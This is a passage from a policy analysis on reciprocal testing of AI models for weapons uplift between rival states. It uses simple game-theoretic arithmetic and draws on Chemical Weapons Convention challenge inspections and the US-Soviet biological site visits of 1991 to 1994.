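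Other governments should therefore check the terms of the test before giving a host credit for agreeing to it. If a host offers its rival two days with a public chat window, d is presumably low, and a host with something to hide would make the same offer. A heavier penalty could compensate for a weak test, but with d at 0.1 and k at 4, L would have to exceed 50. The risk of exposure also falls if the rival might withhold what it finds. A team with d at 0.5 that hides half of what it finds exposes uplift only a quarter of the time, and at that rate both hosts accept.

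In the first row, only hosts whose models give no weapons uplift agree to be tested, so the testers never find any. They still have to search, because a host whose model does give uplift would also agree if it expected the rival not to search.

### False allegations

Suppose the testers might invent a finding. Let a again be the chance that they allege uplift after finding none, and assume that a false allegation hurts the host as much as a true one. A clean host now accepts only if (1 − a)B − aL > k.

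With B at 10, L at 5 and k at 4, that requires a to be below 0.4. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.5, the clean host expects a net gain of 3 and the host with uplift expects a net loss of 3, so consent still distinguishes the two. If a is 0.5, the clean host expects a net loss of 1.5, the same as the host with uplift in the first row of the table, and both hosts refuse.

If r is the chance that the testers report a real find, the gap between the two hosts' expected gains becomes d(r − a)(B + L). Consent to the test, like the rival's silence, is evidence against uplift only if r is greater than a. If r equals a, a host with a clean model expects to gain no more from the test than a host whose model gives uplift.

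The assumption that a false allegation hurts as much as a true one is harsh, because third states will partly discount accusations from a rival known for accusing everyone. This protects hosts whose models give no weapons uplift, but also those whose models do.

### Why a clean host might refuse

A refusal is weaker evidence of uplift when more hosts whose models give no uplift also refuse. Suppose a third state puts the chance that a host's model gives uplift at 20%, and every host whose model does so refuses. If one in ten of the other hosts also refuses because of its secrets, a refusal should raise the third state's estimate to 71%. If six in ten do, the estimate should rise only to 29%.

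*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives reasons to expect that many states would refuse to be tested even when their claims are true. An arms-control agreement needs enough openness for the inspecting state to notice cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. In the paper's formal model, the inspected state cheats if openness is below a minimum, and the inspecting state exploits what it has learned rather than keep the agreement if openness is above a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible in the model. If inspection revealed nothing the inspecting state could exploit, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

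Their argument means that d and k tend to rise together, since testers who see more are more likely to find uplift and also learn more about everything else. If light access puts a host in the second row of the table and deep access puts it in the third, no offer a clean host can make would prove anything.

Coe and Vaynman's main example of an innocent refusal is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they report that almost all the obstruction involved sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and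 his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The officials' inference was wrong but not absurd, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That claim is much harder to establish than the fact that Iraq resisted inspectors when it had no such weapons.

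A state may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had run down. Ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. An AI host could likewise refuse testing if its model is less capable than its government or investors have been told.

A state that refuses a test may also object only to its terms. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided that it could not accept this itself. It then proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that such inspections might embarrass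 their military but would hardly affect the balance of power, and the two sides agreed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. A host that rejects one testing plan but proposes another with a similar chance of detection therefore gives less cause for suspicion than one that rejects every plan.

### The same trade-off in AI

An August 2026 article on the defence and foreign-policy site War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. To check that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The monitor could then learn how fast the other state can mobilize computing power and which sites do national-security work. Analysts might even work out how often a laboratory runs experiments by combining a series of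 narrow compliance reports with data on power use, hiring and supply chains.

The article points out that the monitoring state can store what it collects and analyse it again years later with better AI. This matters for k because a host cannot know, when it consents, how much secrecy it will lose. A cautious government will presumably assume it will lose a lot. As a remedy, the article proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can itself check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. It treats the idea that this would work against a determined state as conjecture.

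Testing a finished model is less intrusive in some ways, since a red team that only sends queries need not enter a data centre or see how the developer trains its models. It is more awkward in others, because the same weights produce the model's help with virology and its help with everything else, so it is hard to let a rival probe one ability thoroughly without showing it the others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines more generally how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses, because states want to limit the weapon without giving up the civilian benefits.

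### A host that does not know its own model

The reasoning so far depends on the host knowing whether its model gives uplift. Developers often don't know this, as the uncertain findings on Anthropic's recent models show, so consent can at most reveal that the host is confident its model gives none.

Agreeing to be tested may not even show that the host is very confident. If the host puts the chance that its model gives uplift at q, its expected net gain from a test without false allegations is B − qd(B + L) − k. With the numbers in the first row of the table, the host accepts whenever q is below 0.8, so a government that thinks its model probably is dangerous could still agree to the test. Consent is more informative when the team is stronger and the penalty is heavier. Raising d to 0.8 lowers the limit on q to 0.5, and also raising L to 20 lowers it to 0.25.

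There are two partial replies. First, the host has usually tested the model already and knows more about it than outsiders do, so its confidence is some evidence. Second, the prospect of a serious hostile test gives the host a reason to find out the truth beforehand. A host that puts q at 0.5, with the first row's other numbers, expects to gain 2.25 if it accepts without checking. If it could check perfectly beforehand and refuse when it found uplift, it would expect to gain 3. When d is only 0.1, the host gains nothing by checking, because it would accept whatever it found.

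A state may also consent for reasons that have little to do with the model. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. A new leader who wants better relations might accept a test that the previous leader would have refused, even though the model and the evidence about it had not changed.

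### Leaders and followers

The country with the best models has the most to lose from showing them. The War on the Rocks article makes a related point about monitoring. A state that trails in AI may welcome early warning of what the other is building, but one that expects its lead to become lasting and decisive has no incentive to give it.

Suppose neither state's model gives uplift, but the leader would lose 12 by exposing its secrets and the follower would lose only 4. The follower accepts testing and the leader refuses. A third state that compared their answers would wrongly conclude that the leader's model was more dangerous. The problem is worse because the most capable models are also the most likely to give uplift, so hosts may be least willing to offer the models most worth testing.

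The leader may, however, have more to gain from being believed, since others fear its models most. If its B were 15, a clean leader would accept even with k at 12, while a leader whose model gives uplift would still refuse with d at 0.5. The leader could also start with an older model, whose secrets are worth less, although the result would apply only to that model. There is a precedent for starting with lower stakes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

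### Reciprocal tests

Each state could test the other's model, so that a host would benefit from what it learned about its rival as well as from being believed. If what it learned is worth 3, a clean host with k at 12 now accepts, because its benefit of 13 exceeds 12. With d at 0.5, a host with uplift still refuses, because its expected benefit is only 5.5. Both hosts refused without reciprocal testing, but now only the clean one accepts, so consent is informative.

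The same bonus can also ruin a working signal. With k at 4, the expected benefit of 5.5 is enough to make a host with uplift accept. Any reward for accepting that does not depend on the model has this effect, and so does any punishment for refusing. If third states, like Grossman's buyers, treat every refusal as an admission, some hosts with uplift will prefer to risk the test. Agreeing to the test then proves nothing, but the result is still evidence. With d at 0.5 and honest reporting, silence from the testers would lower a third state's belief in uplift from 20% to 11%.

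Reciprocity may discourage false allegations, since each side can retaliate against the other's model. It also lets the two sides agree to keep quiet about what they find in each other's models. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and both can be monitored, so reciprocity does not remove the conflict between openness and security. A leading state might reasonably think that seeing the follower's model is not worth showing its own.

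### Agreeing in advance

States could also promise now to accept tests of any future model that meets agreed criteria. When they sign, neither state knows which of those models will give uplift, so signing is valuable as a commitment but reveals almost nothing about a particular model. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes creating commitments and sending costly signals as two separate ways institutions might influence states.

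A host reveals more by keeping testers out after promising to admit them than by making the promise. It can no longer say that it never agreed to the principle, and the rival need not negotiate access from scratch while the host has time to alter the model. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the other side can see when a state closes itself to monitoring before arming, and can respond at once. But a host may have an innocent reason for breaking its promise, such as a research breakthrough since signing that has made its secrets far more valuable. The agreement would therefore need to limit access from the start, or hosts would have good excuses for breaking it.

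The parties would also have to decide how often testers could come. War on the Rocks recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The article describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

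Baker's history suggests that a modest first agreement could still be useful. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Early safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on sites that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Later agreements, called Additional Protocols, made it politically easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites. Baker recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that gives states the legal power to close its gaps quickly when they have the will. He was writing in 2023 about checks on chips used for training, and he thought states would probably accept less burdensome verification for AI than they had for nuclear weapons. For model testing, the equivalent might be a standing right to test a few older models each year, under an agreement that already includes a procedure for adding newer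 ones.

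## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its member states the right to demand searches of one another for chemical weapons. It came into force in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Members declare their relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which routinely inspects declared sites. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, at short notice. The accusing state does not carry out the search itself, but the procedure otherwise looks like a ready model for rival red-teaming.

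### From the request to the review

Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* obliges every member to let the inspectors in. The details are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The main time limits are as follows.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Executive Council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
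| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country |
| Inspected state proposes a different perimeter | 24 hours after the team's arrival |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Talks on the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| Team gets inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
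| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team's return to base |
| Inspected state sees the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |

The challenger sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states at the same time. It must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. It must also explain which rules that state may have broken and give the information behind its concern. The treaty sets no standard of evidence. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which reports on a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, notes that a request can fall far short of a complete case and need not reveal its sources.

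The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The challenger and the inspected state may not take part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to block the inspection. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote to allow the inspection, which also goes ahead if the Council fails to meet in time.

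If the inspected state finds the challenger's perimeter unacceptable, it may propose another. Greengarden, in the 2020 student note *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower one, but under Part X the alternative must include the whole requested area. Tucker describes the opposite tactic, in which the inspected state enlarges the perimeter to give inspectors more ground to cover and itself more places to hide things. If the two sides cannot agree, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final.

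A host that used every deadline would have at least 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and opening the site. Inspectors should get into most declared sites within 27 hours of arriving in the country. During the wait before a challenge inspection, the host and then the inspectors record the vehicles that leave. The inspectors may check trucks but not people or their private cars, and Tucker points out that staff could drive away with incriminating documents. An AI developer could presumably replace a model over a network in far less than five days.

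Once inside, the team works around the clock. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report goes to every member state and contains the team's findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave.

The Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty, whether the request was within its scope, and whether the challenger abused its right. Both states may take part in this review. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether the challenger should pay some of the inspection's costs.

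### What the challenger may do

The Director-General chooses the team from the OPCW's inspectors. No national of the challenging or inspected state may be on it, and inspectors may not take instructions from any government.

The challenger may ask to send one observer, either its own national or a third state's. The inspected state must allow the inspection but may refuse the observer. Under Article IX, it "shall, as a rule, accept" the person proposed, and the final report must record any refusal.

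An observer whom the host accepts may travel to the perimeter and enter the site as far as the host allows. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings and must consider the observer's recommendations, but need not follow them. The observer may stay in touch with the challenger's embassy throughout the inspection. The treaty gives the observer no right to search, take samples or question staff.

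Even this limited role causes trouble. Tucker notes that the observer does not have the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. In a British practice inspection, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information. Tucker advises giving observers enough access to confirm that the inspectors have done a professional job.

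A rival red team therefore goes well beyond a challenge inspection. All its members could be loyal to the challenger, and they would do the searching themselves. A closer legal parallel is another clause of Article IX, which lets any two member states arrange inspections of each other by consent. Rivals have inspected each other directly under other agreements.

Neutral inspectors may not convince the government that most needs convincing, which is the case for using the rival's own people. In 2025 Russia's representative told the UN Security Council that "there can be no talk of trust" in the OPCW's work and accused it of forgery in its report on the Syrian city of Douma. The United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* also records that other Council members praised the organisation. Russia was defending an ally, so its complaint is weak evidence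 of forgery. But it shows that a government can dismiss an unwelcome finding by attacking the inspectors, which is harder when the inspectors are its own.

### Undeclared sites and undeclared models

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared 26 sites. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile within about a year, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that in January 2026, a year after Assad's fall, a UN disarmament official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets had been found at several undeclared locations, according to AP (2026).

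These finds show how much inspectors can miss when they check only what a state has declared. They do not prove that a challenge inspection under Assad would have succeeded, because the inspectors had the help of Syria's new government.

A red team that tests only a declared model would likewise miss undeclared ones. The host could submit its public model, let the rival test it thoroughly and receive an accurate finding of no uplift, while a military laboratory used another model trained on weapons data.

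An AI agreement could try to copy the reach of challenge inspections, but a suspect model is harder to locate than a chemical plant. The challenger has to name a place. A plant stays where it is and may leave traces in the soil and waste water, while a model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another data centre. Inspectors who reached the right building would see rows of computers, and Part X expressly lets the host cover computer systems and log them off to protect secrets. That would prevent inspectors from testing the model, so an AI agreement would need to add a right such as running agreed tests on any model stored at the site.

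Long notice can also weaken an inspection of a known site. In 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council, under a special decision for Syria, ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden recounts that the OPCW gave notice on 19 January 2017 of a visit ten days later. Syria postponed it, citing security, and the inspectors got in on 25 February but did not see every area. By November 2017 they had inspected Barzah twice and found no listed chemicals in their samples and no activities that broke the treaty.

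In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah, which they said was a chemical weapons site. Scientists who worked there said it made medicines. The inspectors' failure to find chemical weapons there cannot settle the dispute, because Syria had five weeks' warning, which may have left them little chance of finding anything. Greengarden thinks Syria could have used that time to move cylinders of chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists.

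### Samples that others can test again

A chemical sample can be credible even to people who do not trust whoever collected it. In 2024, two laboratories independently tested grenade and soil samples from a trench in Ukraine after an OPCW team had checked the chain of custody. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, both found CS, a riot control agent.

A second team can similarly check a successful attempt to get weapons help from a model by giving the same model the same prompts. It may need many tries, because the model's answers may vary.

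The comparison between a laboratory and a red team is weaker when they find nothing. A laboratory that finds no CS can report the smallest quantity its instruments would have detected, but a red team's result also depends on its own skill, so it cannot give such a limit for uplift with any confidence.

Chemical inspections can still miss a great deal. According to Tucker, the OPCW estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. The inspectors' equipment used "blinding" software to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of five settings, the software showed only whether a sample contained any chemical from the treaty's most restricted list, without naming it. The chemist therefore could not tell whether the match was exact or whether the machine was working. The software would not report chemicals that were not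 on the treaty's lists, so inspectors would have to send samples of a suspected new agent to an outside laboratory.

An AI test with a fixed list of tasks would have a similar weakness, and hiding most of the output to protect the host would make that weakness worse.

Tucker's experts doubted that inspectors would find filled munitions. They thought inspectors could expect at most "a whiff of cordite", such as unexplained discrepancies in a plant's records. They wanted the challenger to say in advance that an inspection without proof of a violation does not establish compliance. Before a model test, rival governments could usefully say that a failure to find weapons uplift does not establish that the model gives none.

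### Managed access and the filter against abuse

Managed access has a close counterpart in model testing. At a chemical site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit the analysis of samples to a list of relevant chemicals, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. An AI host might similarly use technical means to deny testers access to the weights and to information about how it trained the model.

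Under Part X, a host that hides something must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden thing is not connected with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use national security as an excuse to conceal a violation. An AI agreement could likewise require a host that refuses to let testers train the model further to give them other evidence about what such training could bring out.

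Tucker warns against treating managed access as a cure-all, because it mainly benefits the host, and inspectors become suspicious when a host asks for too much of it. In the workshop's fictional case, the host offered inspectors five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room contained evidence, they had a one-in-three chance of picking it. Some experts thought the method unsuitable because random selection works best where the spaces look the same and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms to search closely. Red teams could similarly try the model briefly on every agreed topic before choosing which topics to test in depth.

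The Council has 12 hours to vote to block an abusive request. A standing right to test AI models would need a similar safeguard, because a rival could otherwise demand test after test to collect secrets or disrupt a release. A single test by consent would not need one, because the host could decline. In the OPCW, a request goes ahead if 11 Council members decline to block it, so a host's friends cannot easily prevent an inspection. The same rule would do little to stop harassment by a rival with 11 friends of its own. The treaty also sets no limit on the number of requests, and having to pay for an inspection would hardly deter a great power. For AI testing, an annual quota might work better.

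### What practice inspections showed

By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held practice challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. Britain held some of its exercises at government facilities, largely to learn how to protect national security secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that a host could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, but had to prepare the site carefully.

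This finding is encouraging for a host that fears any visit would expose everything. But it concerns buildings, where staff can cover one machine and leave another in view. Hosts cannot separate a model's abilities as easily.

The exercises also revealed practical problems. When hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being led. At one commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. A foreign red team could lose information in the same way when it questions the host's engineers.

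The practice teams had only about ten people, and Tucker thinks a real inspection of a large site could need many more. The workshop's fictional inspection used 30. More importantly, the people playing the host had no real violation to hide and no war or sanctions to fear. The exercises are therefore good evidence that the procedure is workable but give little evidence of how often it would catch a state determined to cheat.

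### A right that states have not used

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection by late 2026. None had been requested when Tucker's workshop met in 2002, and in 2020 Greengarden was still urging the United States and its allies to request the "first ever". Public accounts of the later disputes over Syria and Ukraine describe other procedures. States have often suspected violations. For example, the United States accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

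One reason is the fear of exposing intelligence. A vague request may satisfy the treaty, but inspectors have only 84 hours and need to know where to look. Tucker expects that anything a challenger tells the Executive Council will probably leak, since the council's members report to their governments. A rival red team would have less of this problem because it could follow up its suspicions directly without telling anyone. The host might still infer them from the team's prompts.

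A state that demands an inspection may also soon face a retaliatory demand to open one of its own sites. Greengarden suggests that several states make the request together so that no single state becomes the target.

A challenge is also a serious diplomatic act. Many countries would consider it "a slap in the face" if the challenger had not consulted them privately first, according to Tucker, but consulting would also warn a guilty state to remove evidence. Greengarden reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that a challenger must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union disagrees, pointing out that a draft said states "shall" try to settle their doubts and the negotiators changed this to "should".

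A challenge inspection that finds nothing might leave the challenger worse off. If inspectors had found nothing in Syria, Assad could have presented the result as proof of innocence. A rival government considering an AI test faces the same risk, since a finding of no weapons uplift by its own team could help the host even if the rival still distrusts the model.

States have also had less confrontational options. According to SIPRI, the OPCW asked the Syrian government for explanations when samples taken in Syria in April 2023 contained unexpected chemicals. In October 2023, seven members formally asked Russia to clarify its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. Five more later joined them, and Russia denied the allegation, according to FDD (2024).

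Both sides in that war have invited the OPCW on their own terms. Ukraine has hosted its experts and shown them battlefield evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*. Russia asked for a similar visit in July 2025 after alleging that it had found Ukrainian explosive devices containing toxic chemicals, according to the Russian state media report *Ukraine Using and Mass Producing Chemical Weapons* (2025). On such visits the government chooses what evidence to show, whereas a challenge inspection would take inspectors to places the other side might prefer to keep closed.

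The type of violation alleged may also make a challenge less attractive. Most of the munitions Ukraine reported contain riot control agents, which the treaty allows for some purposes but not as a method of warfare, so finding them in a Russian depot would not by itself prove a violation. A challenge could instead concern the place where troops used them. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that Ukraine cannot request a challenge inspection of its own territory, but that another member could. In November 2026, Britain called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical weapons use in Ukraine, but its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, did not mention a challenge inspection.

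### Whether an unused right still deters

John Bolton, then a senior US arms-control official, argued in 2002 that challenge inspections deter would-be violators. The claim is hard to refute, because a government that decided against building a secret plant would leave no evidence of its decision. Any member can still demand an inspection, and the OPCW has instructions to keep ready for one. A conference of its members also asked it to improve its readiness (OPCW, 2025).

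The threat, however, depends on another state requesting an inspection. Let s be the chance that another state challenges a violator, d the chance that inspectors then find the violation, G what the violator gains by cheating, and L what it loses if exposed. The violator is deterred if s × d × L is greater than G. If d and s are both 0.5, L has to be more than four times G. If decades of disuse have cut s to 0.02, L has to be more than 100 times G. These values are illustrative, but better inspectors cannot deter a violator if no state ever requests an inspection.

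Tucker adds that a violator with filled munitions on site would almost certainly refuse entry, because refusing would damage it less than discovery would. In that case, the deterrent is the threat of consequences for refusing. That threat may also be weakening, since no state has ever faced such consequences and nobody knows what the other members would do.

Syria is the most damaging case for Bolton's argument. Its government hid munitions for years and continued to use chemical weapons, although every other member had the right to demand an inspection. But Assad may have been unusually hard to deter, because he was fighting for survival and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect him. A government that depends more on trade and its reputation might still be deterred. Even so, the right to demand an inspection seems to have lost much of its force. Tucker warned elsewhere that the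 longer it stayed unused, the more politically charged a first request would become and the more proof others would expect.

His workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, because a request would no longer seem extraordinary. An AI agreement could give each state a fixed number of tests a year from the start and expect it to use them. Requesting a test would then imply no accusation, and a clean result would not embarrass the state that asked. But the host would expose more of its secrets, even in years when nobody suspected it of anything. The tests would also need funding. In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections, and in October 2026 its Director-General warned that late payments by members might force it to cut core activities, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

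## Cases in which a rival's own experts did the inspecting

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have all sent their own specialists to inspect one another's weapons sites, without a neutral organisation as intermediary. The closest match to a rival red team is a series of visits to biological facilities between 1991 and 1994. Much of the equipment there could be used for medicine as well as weapons, so the visitors had to judge what a site could do and what its staff intended, rather than simply count objects.

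### Biological sites, 1991 to 1994

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in written testimony to the US Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed on-site verification from Britain's draft. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of theirs at the end of 1971, and ran part of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, Mikhail Gorbachev invited them to send a team.

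Two participants have described what followed. Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who went on every visit by either side, gives his account in *The Trilateral Agreement*. Kanatjan Alibekov, then Biopreparat's first deputy director, gives the Soviet side in a memoir he wrote as Ken Alibek after leaving for the United States in 1992.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
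| December 1991 | Soviet | Fort Detrick, Dugway Proving Ground, Pine Bluff and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk; Obolensk again |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease centre in the United States; Evans Medical in Liverpool |

On the first Western visit, fifteen Americans and Britons, including interpreters, went to four institutes. Alibek recalls in *Biohazard* that Biopreparat had about 40 facilities, and the Ministry of Defence refused to open any of its own. Kelly and Alibek differ on how the four were chosen. Kelly writes that Pasechnik's knowledge of them determined the choice, while Alibek says the Foreign Ministry left it to Biopreparat, which looked for sites it could sacrifice. They may both be partly right, because Alibek expected the visitors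 to insist on seeing Pasechnik's old institute, where staff had already cleared out the evidence of weapons research.

Months of talks about access had given the hosts time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. Alibek describes how they then used up the two days allowed at each site. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry, and institute directors stocked up on vodka and gave long lectures and lunches. At Obolensk, the director warned the visitors that entering some laboratories might mean weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had already had the buildings disinfected and knew they were safe.

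The visitors saw a good deal anyway. Chris Davis, who led the British group, reached a dark room at Obolensk where the light supposedly did not work. After a scuffle over his flashlight, he found dents in the walls that looked like explosion marks. A Soviet scientist blamed the builders' hammers, forgetting the prepared explanation that the explosions were for defensive research. Kelly reports that technical staff at Koltsovo admitted working on smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said a powerful milling machine was for grinding salt.

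The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but without what Kelly calls a "smoking gun". Biopreparat reported the visit to its superiors as a kind of victory, because the foreigners had become suspicious but could prove nothing. The visitors had brought no special equipment. Alibek had feared for months that they would bring monitors able to detect viral DNA, which would have given them irrefutable evidence of smallpox. A red team that can only question a model and its developers through a supervised interface would have similar trouble proving its conclusions to others.

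The American and British governments kept the team's reports classified and pursued the matter in private. By Leitenberg's count, their leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal records in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the programme. These records independently support Kelly's and Alibek's accounts of deception.

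The Soviet Union had insisted on seeing American sites in return. The 13 Soviet delegates included seven from the military, four from Biopreparat and two from the Foreign Ministry. At Fort Detrick, their hosts handed them a map and asked which buildings they wanted to enter.

Soviet military intelligence had told the team to look for a round building at Fort Detrick that might be a test chamber. The building held a pile of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed. The same explanation had been false in Leningrad, but the visitors expected a lie in both places. Elsewhere on the tour, one officer climbed on a laboratory bench to remove ceiling tiles, and another stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to confirm what it was.

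Some of what the Soviet inspectors saw did come from a weapons programme. Kelly lists decaying storage bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled test chambers and a small production capability at Fort Detrick, and working test grids at Dugway. According to Alibek, the condition of the equipment was the telling evidence. He remembers dust on the floor at Pine Bluff, cracked insulation on the tanks and a discarded notebook from 1973. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme.

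The Soviet experts' private conclusions are harder to establish than their side's allegations. Alibek writes that by the end of the Pine Bluff visit he was convinced the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme, and that Lev Sandakchiev, the head of the Koltsovo institute, had already said so at Dugway. The military members disagreed. Before the trip, Biopreparat's director, Yury Kalinin, had reportedly told a colleague to bring back evidence of American weapons whatever the team saw. Afterwards, he and that colleague attached a summary to the team's ten-page report, claiming that the visit proved the United States still had a weapons programme. The military directorate in charge of biological weapons recommended that Russia's offensive research continue.

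Kelly confirms that the Soviet side made an allegation, but he describes a weaker one, that the United States had a "mothballed" capability. He thinks this was an obvious attempt to match Western concerns about the Soviet programme. Alibek is the only source for the private change of mind, Kalinin's instruction and the attached summary. Alibek had reasons to make himself look candid and his old superiors dishonest, since he had quarrelled with Kalinin and later worked on biodefence in the United States. But Kelly valued the information Alibek gave after defecting. Leitenberg's finding that Soviet intelligence never located any offensive American work between 1971 and 1992 also gives Alibek's account some indirect support.

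If Alibek is right, the inspectors' superiors introduced the false allegation. Two of the team's scientists had reached the correct answer, but their government received a different one. Testing only the skill and honesty of a rival's red team would not catch this. The team's findings would have to reach other governments before its superiors could rewrite them.

The United States had given Moscow a reason for doubt. Leitenberg recounts that a disinformation effort by the FBI and the US Army continued after 1969, and that a double agent told the Soviets that Washington was secretly keeping its offensive programme. Officials stopped the operation by mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas think the false belief may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Leitenberg concluded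 from interviews that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. These judgments are compatible because the first concerns the size of the anthrax work and the second concerns the programme's existence. If a host has lied about its capabilities before, even a generous inspection may not convince its rival.

The biggest loss of secrets from the December tour probably came through Alibek, who had talked to a Pentagon official accompanying the team and kept her business card. The next year he used it to arrange his emigration, which gave the United States as senior a source on Biopreparat as it could have hoped for.

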